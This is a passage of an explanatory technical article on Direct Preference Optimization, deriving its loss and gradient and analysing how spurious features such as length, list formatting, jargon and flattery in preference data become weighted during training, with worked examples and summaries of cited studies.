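# Annotator Agreement and Spurious Patterns in the Preference Data Used for DPO

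## How DPO learns from preference pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two responses, one labeled chosen (better) and the other rejected. A language model assigns a probability to any text that might follow a prompt, and DPO uses the pairs to shift those probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers of open models still use it in 2026. The model learns whatever separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. This includes quality, but it may also include spurious features, which are properties such as length that predict the label without making a response better. Training can make such a feature more pronounced in the model's responses than it was in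 the data. People who build preference data can measure how often independent annotators agree on a label, and they can balance the pairs across kinds of task. How much either step helps depends on how DPO uses each pair to change the model.

Suppose the prompt asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. One response reads: "Starch in bread recrystallises as it ages, and it does so fastest just above freezing, which makes the crumb firm. Keep the loaf at room temperature, or freeze it." The other reads: "Because the air in a fridge is dry." An annotator picks the first, which is the right choice because it names the actual cause. But the first response is also longer, at 29 words against 8, and it has two sentences, a technical term and unrequested advice. The label records which response won but not why, so a model could learn from any of these differences.

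### Where the pairs come from

In the original experiments on dialogue and summarisation, people chose the preferred responses. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two model-written responses and a label showing which one a person preferred.

Many later pipelines replace the human annotator with an LLM judge, which ranks several models' answers to the same prompt. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites work finding that length and formatting influence LLM judgments. The 2023 DPO paper found a similar bias when it used GPT-4 to evaluate finished models rather than to label training data. When asked only which of two summaries was better, GPT-4 preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. It gave DPO's summaries a 47% win rate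 against a rival method's, while human raters gave them 58%. When the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, GPT-4's figure rose to 54%.

A third source produces preference pairs without a person or model judging the responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) introduced a rule that always takes the chosen response from the larger of two models and the rejected response from the smaller. The Allen Institute for AI applied this rule to its open model family Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that the chosen responses came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. For the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3, they added pairs that a GPT model had judged. The chosen responses tended to be longer in both sources. Before any filtering, the chosen response was longer by more than 538 tokens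 (words or pieces of words) in about a fifth of the judged pairs, and by more than 564 tokens in about a fifth of the pairs that the size rule produced. The bread example is therefore an ordinary but mild case of this pattern.

### From a score difference to a loss

To learn from such labels, a training method needs some account of how the quality of two responses bears on which one wins. DPO takes it from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

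$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this model in two stages. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes them alongside DPO. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, on labelled pairs to predict the scores *r*. They then have the language model generate responses and train it to favour those with high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a fixed copy of the language model from the start of this training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler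 divergence, which measures how much the two models' probability distributions differ, and a setting called beta (β) controls its strength. The procedure requires several networks and constant sampling from the language model.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the second stage has a solution on paper. For any score function, the policy (the model regarded as a rule for producing responses) that best trades score against drift is

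$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, and *Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing *Z*(*x*) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But *Z*(*x*) depends on the prompt alone, so both responses in a pair share it, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. The term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of each label that contains no reward model, only the language model and its reference copy. DPO trains the language model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss:

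$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the preference dataset 𝒟, *y<sub>c</sub>* and *y<sub>r</sub>* are the chosen and rejected responses, and π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, with adjustable parameters θ. The implicit reward of a response is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under π<sub>θ</sub> to its probability under the reference model. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. The loss for a pair is minus the log of σ(margin), which shrinks as the margin grows.

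Invented numbers for the bread pair show the arithmetic. The probability of a whole response is a product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it is tiny, and it is usually far tinier for a long response. Take β = 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper, and a model some way into training:

| Response | Reference model | Model in training | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (29 words) | 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4 | 0.1 × ln 4 = 0.139 |
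| Rejected (8 words) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 0.1 × ln 0.5 = −0.069 |

The margin is 0.139 + 0.069 = 0.208, so σ(0.208) = 0.552 and the loss is −ln 0.552 = 0.59. At the start of training both ratios were 1, so the margin was 0 and the loss was ln 2, or 0.69, as it is for every pair at that point. The model in training still gives the short answer more than a hundred billion times the probability of the long one, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on how the model's probabilities have changed relative to the reference model's.

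The parameter β determines how far the model must move from the reference model to reach a given margin. For the formula to give the label a probability of 90%, the margin must reach about 2.2. With β = 0.1, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must rise to about 3.5 billion times their value in the reference model. With β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, they must rise to 81 times that value. A smaller β is therefore a weaker constraint on how far the model moves from the reference model.

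### Which pairs push hardest

Training changes the parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Writing *m* for the margin, the gradient that the 2023 paper derives is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

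The bracket on the right gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−*m*) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 for every pair when training begins, and has fallen to 0.45 for the bread pair above. A pair that the model orders correctly with a margin of 3 has a weight of 0.05, while a pair that it orders wrongly by the same amount has a weight of 0.95, about twenty times as much. The update therefore depends mostly on pairs the model still gets wrong, and little on those it orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

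"Wrong" here means contrary to the label, and the formula does not distinguish a hard pair from a mislabelled one. If an annotator marked the dry-air answer as chosen by mistake, a model that had moved towards the starch answer would have a negative margin on that pair, and training on the pair would push it back towards the dry-air answer with a weight above one half.

### Logistic regression on differences

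What, then, does all this pushing build up? The answer is easiest to see in a simplified model. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, assume that a response can be described by a list of numerical features φ(*x*, *y*), and that the policy scores it by a weighted sum of them:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big)$$

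The log-probability of a response is then θ<sup>⊤</sup>φ(*x*, *y*) minus a term that depends only on the prompt. Suppose the reference model has the same form, with weights θ<sub>ref</sub>. Subtract its log-probability, and the log-ratio becomes (θ − θ<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>⊤</sup>φ(*x*, *y*), again up to a term in the prompt alone. Subtract the rejected response's log-ratio from the chosen one's, and the prompt term cancels, just as *Z*(*x*) did. With Δφ for the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, the DPO loss for one pair is

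$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})^\top \Delta\phi\big)$$

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs are the feature differences, and the outcome is always that the chosen response wins. Training adjusts the coefficients, θ − θ<sub>ref</sub>, so that the weighted sum of differences best predicts the labels.

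In these terms, the bread pair can be described with just two features, correctness (1 or 0) and length in tens of words (2.9 or 0.8). The difference Δφ is (1, 2.1). Suppose one model's coefficients have moved by (2.1, 0), so that it has learned only to favour correct answers, and another's have moved by (0, 1), so that it has learned only to favour longer ones. With β = 0.1, both have a margin of 0.21 and a loss of 0.59 on this pair, but they behave differently on new prompts. The first has multiplied the odds of a correct answer against an incorrect one by about 8, regardless of their lengths. The second has multiplied the odds of the longer answer by about 2.7 for every ten extra words, whether or not it is correct.

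Only other pairs can separate correctness from length. If the dataset has enough pairs in which a short correct answer is preferred to a long incorrect one, a model that relies only on length orders them wrongly, so their weights rise and training reduces the length coefficient. If such pairs are rare, they do little to reduce it. Moya and colleagues divide the features into causal and spurious ones for their analysis, but the loss contains a single list of coefficients and treats them all alike.

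The reduction to logistic regression is exact only if the model is log-linear in a fixed list of features. Real language models compute their own features, which change during training. Moya and colleagues chose the log-linear setting because it is tractable, and they report that the same mechanisms appear in neural networks and in large language models. The central point does not depend on linearity. For each pair, the loss takes in only the label and four probabilities (two responses under two models). It has no input for what made the chosen response better, so the model can learn quality only as one more regularity that predicts the label.

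### DPO in open training recipes

DPO became popular because it took little compute. The 2023 experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning at its best setting. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review of the field, calls DPO a standard alternative for open-weight models. *WildTrace* (2026) lists it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the three usual methods of post-training (training after the initial training on general text).

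In current recipes, DPO tends to come between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning instead of replacing reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 developers ran supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO on 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning. In the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, the DPO stage raised the score on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 74.4 to 86.6, while the score on their safety tests fell from 92.1 to 88.9. They used a variant of the loss that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, with a beta of 5. For a 50-token response, this scales the log-ratio by the same amount as a beta of 0.1 without the division. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model whose developers reused one of Olmo 3's preference datasets. Their first attempt left the model less accurate than it had been before DPO, and they had to switch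 off two mechanisms that balance the load between parts of its network. When developers reuse a dataset in this way, any regularity in it can also pass into a second family of models.

The Olmo 3 results also support the view that DPO learns from the difference between two responses. Ettinger and colleagues' reasoning model got worse when they fine-tuned it further on worked solutions from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but it improved when they used DPO to train it on pairs that matched responses from that model with much poorer ones from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Judged pairs taken mostly from strong models gave no gain over the developers' older data (an average of 55.4 against 55.5 on their development benchmarks), probably because the two responses in a pair were too alike. Adding weak models to the pool and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised the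 average to 57.4. A much smaller model can supply the contrast DPO needs with little compute, but its answers differ from the larger model's in style as well as quality. Curci and colleagues argue that using a fixed pair of models makes these stylistic differences a predictor of the label across the whole dataset.

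## What makes a pattern in preference data spurious

A feature is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data, but changing it while keeping everything else that bears on quality the same would make a response neither better nor worse by the standard the developer wants the labels to express. If the change would make the response better or worse, the feature is a quality feature. A stylistic difference that runs through a whole dataset and correctness both predict the label, but correctness is not spurious because it is a quality feature.

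### The invariance test

In the bread example, replacing "recrystallises" with "turns back into crystals" removes the technical term and adds three words, but the answer still explains staling equally well. So on this prompt, neither the jargon nor the extra words make the answer good. Replacing the starch explanation with the dry-air one makes the answer wrong, so correctness is a quality feature.

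Moya and colleagues build this test into their theory by assuming that human preferences do not change when someone alters the spurious features and holds the causal ones fixed. They also accept that real annotators may respond to spurious features, for instance by favouring a longer or more formal answer over another with the same content. The assumption must therefore be about the preferences the developer wants the model to learn, and the labels are imperfect evidence of those preferences.

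Some of Olmo 3's preference pairs are labelled only by the size of the model that wrote each response, so replacing a correct answer with a wrong one would not change the label. If a feature counted as spurious whenever changing it left the label the same, correctness would be spurious in these pairs. The test for spuriousness must therefore refer to a standard for judging responses, not to the labelling procedure.

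Could enough labels reveal the standard? Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that they could not if all annotators share a bias. In their model, annotator *k* acts on a perceived score

$$\tilde r_k(x,y) = r(x,y) + \theta_k\,\delta(x,y)$$

where *r* is the true score, δ is 1 if the response has some attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and θ<sub>k</sub> is the annotator's bias towards that attribute. Suppose two responses differ only in that one uses a list, and every annotator picks the list version 73% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 1 in perceived score. The list may be worth 1, with unbiased annotators. It may be worth nothing, with every annotator biased by 1. A split of 0.4 and 0.6 works too. All of these predict exactly the same labels, so collecting more labels doesn't help.

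The labels show how annotators differ if their comparisons overlap enough. If a second annotator picks the list version only half the time, the two biases differ by 1 no matter how the rest is divided. But Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of how to divide the rest a normative decision, so two teams can disagree about whether lists are spurious without either misreading the data.

### Single-feature accuracy

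The other half of the definition, that the feature predicts the label, is easier to measure. Single-feature accuracy is how often one feature alone picks out the chosen response, with half credit when both responses have the same amount of it:

$$A(f) = P\big(f(y_c) > f(y_r)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(f(y_c) = f(y_r)\big)$$

Here is an invented dataset of ten pairs. Each cell gives the chosen response first and the rejected one second.

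| Pair | Words | Uses a list | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 / 60 | yes / no | yes / no |
| 2 | 90 / 40 | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 200 / 150 | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 4 | 75 / 75 | no / no | yes / no |
| 5 | 50 / 110 | no / yes | yes / no |
| 6 | 140 / 80 | yes / no | no / yes |
| 7 | 60 / 30 | no / no | yes / yes |
| 8 | 180 / 90 | yes / no | yes / yes |
| 9 | 45 / 70 | no / no | yes / no |
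| 10 | 100 / 85 | no / no | yes / no |

The chosen response is longer in seven of the ten pairs and equal in one. Counting a tie as half, length has an accuracy of 0.7 + 0.05 = 75%. Only the chosen response has a list in three pairs, only the rejected response has one in pair 5, and the other six pairs show no difference, so lists have an accuracy of 0.3 + 0.3 = 60%. An accuracy of 50% would mean that a feature gives no information, while one well below 50% is still informative because it means the feature is associated with being rejected.

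Many papers count only the pairs in which the two responses differ in the feature. By that measure lists score three out of four, or 75%, which looks much stronger than 60%. If a share *d* of the pairs differ and the feature wins a share *a* of those, the accuracy over all pairs is 0.5 + *d*(*a* − 0.5), which here is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6. Ten pairs are also far too few to conclude anything. Nine of them differ in length, and a fair coin would favour the longer response in seven or more of those about 9% of the time.

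Correctness wins in six pairs, ties in three and loses in one, so it scores 75%, the same as length. The measure can therefore show that a feature predicts the label, but not whether the feature is spurious.

### Testing a feature by rewriting

Researchers can carry out the thought experiment on actual text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. They then had the model rewrite the result back towards the original and compared the two rewrites, so that any general effect of rewriting would affect both versions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) instead removed patterns such as bold text, lists and emojis from responses that already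 contained them, producing 200 pairs per pattern. If the judge is indifferent to the pattern, the version that has it should win 50% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

Neither method guarantees that quality stays the same. Removing a link may remove something a reader could use, and turning a list into prose can make instructions harder to follow.

Where rewriting is impractical, researchers can screen features in other ways. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected votes, prizes and editorial decisions on 2.8 million texts and searched for criteria that predict these outcomes. They checked whether each criterion picked up something outside the text, such as the time of day of a post, and whether it merely correlated with another criterion, as first-person language may correlate with a popular genre. They then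 used a language model to check whether the criterion described anything of value.

That audit works only for criteria that someone can put into words. Spangher and colleagues estimate that stated criteria capture at least 85% of the preference their best models can predict in mathematics, code, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in fields such as creative writing and peer review. They do not claim that the remainder is human tacit knowledge. Still, an unexplained predictor could be a quality that nobody has yet described, and a developer who deletes it as spurious may lose something readers value.

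### Noise, minority tastes and features that suit some tasks

People easily mistake other irregularities in preference data for spurious features. The simplest is random label noise. If annotators flip a share ε of the labels at random, a single-feature accuracy of *A* becomes 0.5 + (1 − 2ε)(*A* − 0.5). Flipping 20% of labels lowers an accuracy of 75% to 65% and leaves 50% unchanged. Random errors weaken every pattern, including those that reflect quality, but create new ones only by chance in a small sample.

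Careless votes can follow a pattern, however. *compar:IA* (2026) describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, where some users may vote based on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers properly. The paper classes this as noise. Random clicks do add noise, but a voter who skims and picks the longer answer errs in the same direction each time, and a model can learn that bias toward length.

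A minority preference can look like noise in the pooled labels even though the people who hold it made no error. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) audited seven preference datasets. One of them, Community Alignment, includes an annotator ID with each label, so they could estimate a separate effect for each person. The pooled labels strongly favour bulleted lists, but they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Annotators varied about twice as much on this feature as on the next most divisive one. Paragraphs are the better format for those who prefer them, so a model with a single style can't suit everybody.

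Some features improve answers to some prompts but not others. In the same dataset, responses that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options had a win rate (the share of comparisons a response wins) 34 percentage points lower. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the centre or on the left politically. If a user asked for a low-carbon route to Rome, the same emphasis would be a quality feature. The invariance test therefore has to hold the prompt fixed. An average over tasks can also hide a pattern. For example, if lists won 80% of comparisons on how-to questions and 20% on condolence letters, their win rate over an even mix of the two would be 50%.

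### How much of the preference for length is earned

Length is the hardest case for the definition because adding words usually adds content. The starch answer beat the dry-air answer partly because it contained an explanation and a remedy, and neither fits into eight words. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) try to separate length from the content that comes with it. They treat the quality a judge perceives as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency, absence of toxicity and other properties that don't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in a response given the instruction, which they estimate with conditional entropy.

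The main experiments used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 answered them under various prompts and judged each answer against one it had written with no special prompt. To test desirability, some prompts asked for biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or padded answers. The measured information in these answers stayed close to that of the ordinary ones, but they all won far less than half the time. Another condition repeated the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information. Its win rate also fell below 50%, so extra length alone was not enough to make GPT-4 prefer an answer.

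They then varied the information and placed no constraint on desirability. Concise answers won 16% of comparisons and detailed ones 66%. A further set of answers, written to fixed word ranges, traces the relation in more detail:

| Average words | Measured information | Win rate against the ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 364 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 414 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 435 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 447 | 71.2% |
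| 913 | 456 | 67.0% |

At first, extra words add a lot of information and the win rate rises steeply. Between 708 and 913 words, the text grows by 29% but the measured information grows by only 2%, and the win rate drops. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of desirability, such as poorer consistency, in very long answers.

Twenty-five professionals and researchers in the technology industry showed much the same preference, favouring the detailed answers 62% of the time and the concise ones 11%. Against ordinary answers from the same word range, the detailed answers' win rate fell to 56% with human raters and 55% with GPT-4. Much of their advantage therefore came from being longer. But matching for length also removes any advantage the detailed answers had from containing more information, so the drop does not measure the spurious part alone.

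The experiments support the claim that some of the preference for length is a preference for information, but they don't show how much. Measured information and word count rise together in the table, and no condition adds harmless filler. Pasting an answer three times comes closest, but any reader would take the result for a malfunction.

Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to separating length from content with rewrites meant to lengthen an answer through redundancy. The automated judges and reward models they tested chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. The separation is still imperfect, because their sample rewrite of an answer about exercise adds mentions of 30 minutes a day and lower cortisol. It is reasonable to treat length as spurious only when useful content is held fixed, and to regard any raw length statistic as an upper bound on the problem.

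### Patterns in real datasets

Chosen responses are longer than rejected ones in most of the datasets that researchers have examined, and Hu and colleagues found that this generally holds across 14 widely used ones. But the gap varies a lot. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%, and length alone barely separates them.

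Formatting and content are harder to audit because somebody has to decide what to look for. To avoid relying on a fixed list, Movva and colleagues convert both responses to numerical representations and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference. This small network re-expresses each difference using a few of 32 features. A language model then describes each feature in words, and a logistic regression estimates how the feature changes the win rate when the difference in word count is held constant. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so their figures describe taste in open-ended conversation.

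| Pattern | Dataset | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | LMSYS-Arena, votes by users | Average words, chosen and rejected | 192 and 160 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Length | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | Average words, chosen and rejected | 325 and 239 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Length | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 as judge | Average words, chosen and rejected | 198 and 175 | Zhang and colleagues |
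| List formatting | Skywork, sample of 2,500 | Share chosen when only one response has it | 65.5% | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Headings, lists and bold | LMArena | Change in win rate, length held constant | +19 points | Movva and colleagues |
| Paragraphs instead of bullets | Community Alignment | Change in win rate, length held constant | −48 points | Movva and colleagues |
| Jargon | Skywork, sample of 2,500 | Share chosen when only one response has it | 54.4% | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
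| Uncertainty or deflection | HH-RLHF | Change in win rate, length held constant | −14 points | Movva and colleagues |

These measures are not interchangeable. The 65.5% for lists covers only pairs in which exactly one response used a list. If those made up 40% of all pairs, the single-feature accuracy would be about 56%. The changes in win rate come from a regression, and Movva and colleagues stress that they describe associations, but they also point out that a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused anyone's choice.

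Formatting is the most consistent of these patterns, while most others depend on the dataset. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogue dataset from the original DPO experiments. A critical stance that dwells on bad consequences, roughly the opposite of sycophancy, raises the win rate on Reddit but lowers it in Community Alignment. Developers who mix such datasets may be training on contradictory preferences.

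The evidence on agreement with the user and on vagueness comes mainly from rewritten pairs. In experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more flattering version about half the time, as expected if flattery didn't affect their choices. The reward models in the study, all trained on Skywork data, contradicted the human majority in more than half of the pairs for vagueness and more than half of those for jargon. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. A modest imbalance in the labels, like the 54.4% for jargon, can therefore accompany a much stronger preference in a model trained on them, although the study doesn't establish that the imbalance is the cause.

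### Annotators, judges and the models that write the responses

Annotators can introduce patterns into the data. The preference for lists is a fairly clear example, because in the rewritten pairs people chose the structured version about as often as the reward models scored it higher. The content was nominally the same, so the preference was for the layout. Whether that preference is spurious depends on the standard used, since a developer might well count an answer that is easy to scan as a better answer.

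Annotators' tastes can also conflict with the standard. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between anonymous chatbots, refusing a request lowers the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect Movva and colleagues found there. In the strongest examples, users overwhelmingly voted against a response that correctly refused a toxic request and for one that often contained unsafe content. By a safety standard, the refusal is the better response in those pairs, so the labels are wrong. A filter that looks only for irrelevant surface features would miss these errors.

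LLM judges can also favour a response for its formatting or flattery. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs that were identical except for one pattern, it preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with an emoji 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. From the preference datasets, they conclude that GPT-4 has most of the same formatting preferences as people, but more strongly, and that it also favours emojis and links, which people do not. This comparison is loose because the human and GPT-4 labels come from different prompts and responses. The result for flattery is firmer because people and models judged the same kind of rewritten pairs. LLM judges picked the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

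The judge's instructions also seem to affect spurious patterns. Formatting patterns are weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored each response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness before anyone derived a preference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring specific qualities reduces the influence of layout, though they did not compare judgments of the same pairs with and without the rubric.

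Other patterns exist before any labelling starts, because the models that wrote the responses differ in both ability and style. *Style over Substance* (2026) reports an example from data in which judges compared descriptions of emotions. A simple predictor given only the identity of the model that wrote each response scored 65.5, on a scale where guessing gives about 50. A predictor given only the response lengths scored 56.1. The models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and the wordiest model won only 63% of the time. In such data, any stylistic trait of a frequent winner will predict the label, even if no judge cares about that trait.

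The way developers sample responses also limits which patterns can arise, because annotators can't express a preference about something that never differs between the responses they compare. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses differ more in substance, because a single model produced four answers meant to reflect diverse values.

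The length pattern in AlpacaEval probably reflects both the judge's preference and a difference between writers. Chosen responses are 36% longer than rejected ones, the widest gap in the table. GPT-4 was the judge and also wrote the reference answer in every comparison, averaging 364 words in the version Hu and colleagues used. If a strong model writes long responses and often wins, length will predict the label even when the judge considers only content. Rewriting responses to change their length but not their content helps separate the two explanations. A judge that prefers length will keep choosing the longer version, but if the pattern comes only from the writers, the rate at which the longer version wins will fall towards 50%.

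Removing a pattern of the second kind has a drawback, however, because a better model's style appears in its better answers. *Style over Substance* trained judges to ignore the styles of frequent winners, but cautions that this may also discard legitimate signs of quality that vary with style.

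## Why DPO gives weight to spurious patterns

Length, layout and the habits of a frequent winner predict the label in many preference datasets, but that alone doesn't show that DPO learns to favour them. Training fits all the features at once, so a feature that predicts the label well by itself can get no weight if another feature accounts for everything it predicts. Moya and colleagues work out the final weights for the log-linear policy, whose DPO loss is a logistic regression on feature differences. They also assume that margins stay close to zero, where σ is nearly linear.

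### From the first step to the final weights

Write *w* for θ − θ<sub>ref</sub>, the change in the policy's coefficients since training began. A pair's margin is then *m* = β*w*<sup>⊤</sup>Δφ, and the pair contributes −βσ(−*m*)Δφ to the gradient. At the start every margin is 0 and every σ(−*m*) is one half, so the average gradient is

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$$

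Because training moves against the gradient, the first step changes each feature's weight in proportion to μ, the average amount by which chosen responses exceed rejected ones in that feature. In the AlpacaEval data, chosen responses tend to be longer, so the weight on length rises from the first step. It would rise whether those responses were longer because the judge prefers length, because they have better content, or because one model tends to write more.

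As the margins grow, the factor σ(−*m*) moves away from one half. For small margins it is close to ½ − *m*/4, and substituting this into the gradient gives

$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma w, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top]$$

The matrix Σ contains the second moments of the feature differences. Its diagonal entries are the average squared difference in each feature. Each entry off the diagonal is the average product of the differences in two features, which is large when the two tend to rise together. The weights stop changing when the gradient is zero:

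$$\Sigma w = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

For one quality feature *c* and one spurious feature *s*, the solution for the spurious weight is

$$w_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

Moya and colleagues call the part with μ<sub>s</sub> "mean spurious bias" because it comes from the spurious feature being more common in chosen responses. They call the part with μ<sub>c</sub> "correlation leakage" because it comes from the link between that feature and quality.

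Suppose both features have a second moment of 1, their cross-moment Σ<sub>cs</sub> is 0.6, and chosen responses lead by 0.5 in quality on average. The final weights then depend on the average lead in the spurious feature:

| Average spurious lead | Spurious weight (× 2/β) | Quality weight (× 2/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.469 | 0.781 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.156 | 0.406 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.313 |

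With these moments, the best straight-line prediction is that a response leading by one unit in quality leads by 0.6 in the spurious feature. An average quality lead of 0.5 therefore predicts an average spurious lead of 0.3. If the actual spurious lead is 0.3, the spurious feature adds nothing to what quality already explains, and its final weight is zero. If the actual lead is 0.4, it exceeds the prediction by 0.1, and the model gives the spurious feature some weight, part of which is taken from quality.

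The top row shows that leakage can make the model avoid a spurious feature, even one that usually accompanies quality. In this row, the feature is no more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Among responses of equal quality, those with more of the feature must therefore be rejected more often, so the model learns a negative weight for it. Positive correlation with quality by itself lowers the spurious weight. A model that avoids lists for this reason still relies on a feature that does not itself make a response better.

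Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach a related result for product recommendation systems in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*. They consider hidden circumstances, such as a lockdown that raises demand for both medical supplies and fitness equipment, and state that a feature gains weight during DPO if it is more common in preferred outputs than in rejected ones. That condition is enough to determine the first step of training but not the final result in the two-feature model, because the row with a lead of 0.3 meets the condition and finishes with no spurious weight.

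These figures are approximate because the margins in the example are not very small. At a spurious lead of 0.4, a typical margin is about 1, where the straight-line approximation of σ is off by less than 0.02. At a margin of 2, the error can approach 0.12. Changing β doesn't change the margins, because the weights scale with 1/β and are multiplied by β to get the margins. For larger margins, Moya and colleagues scale up the whole solution to allow for the flattening of σ, which leaves the ratio of spurious weight to quality weight unchanged. In their simulations, the uncorrected formula underestimated how much the model relied on spurious features.

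### Labels that depend only on quality

The main theorem is that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if μ<sub>s</sub> or Σ<sub>cs</sub> is nonzero. "Generically" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, so averages picked at random have zero probability of being an exception. In the example, the weight is zero only when the average spurious lead is 0.3.

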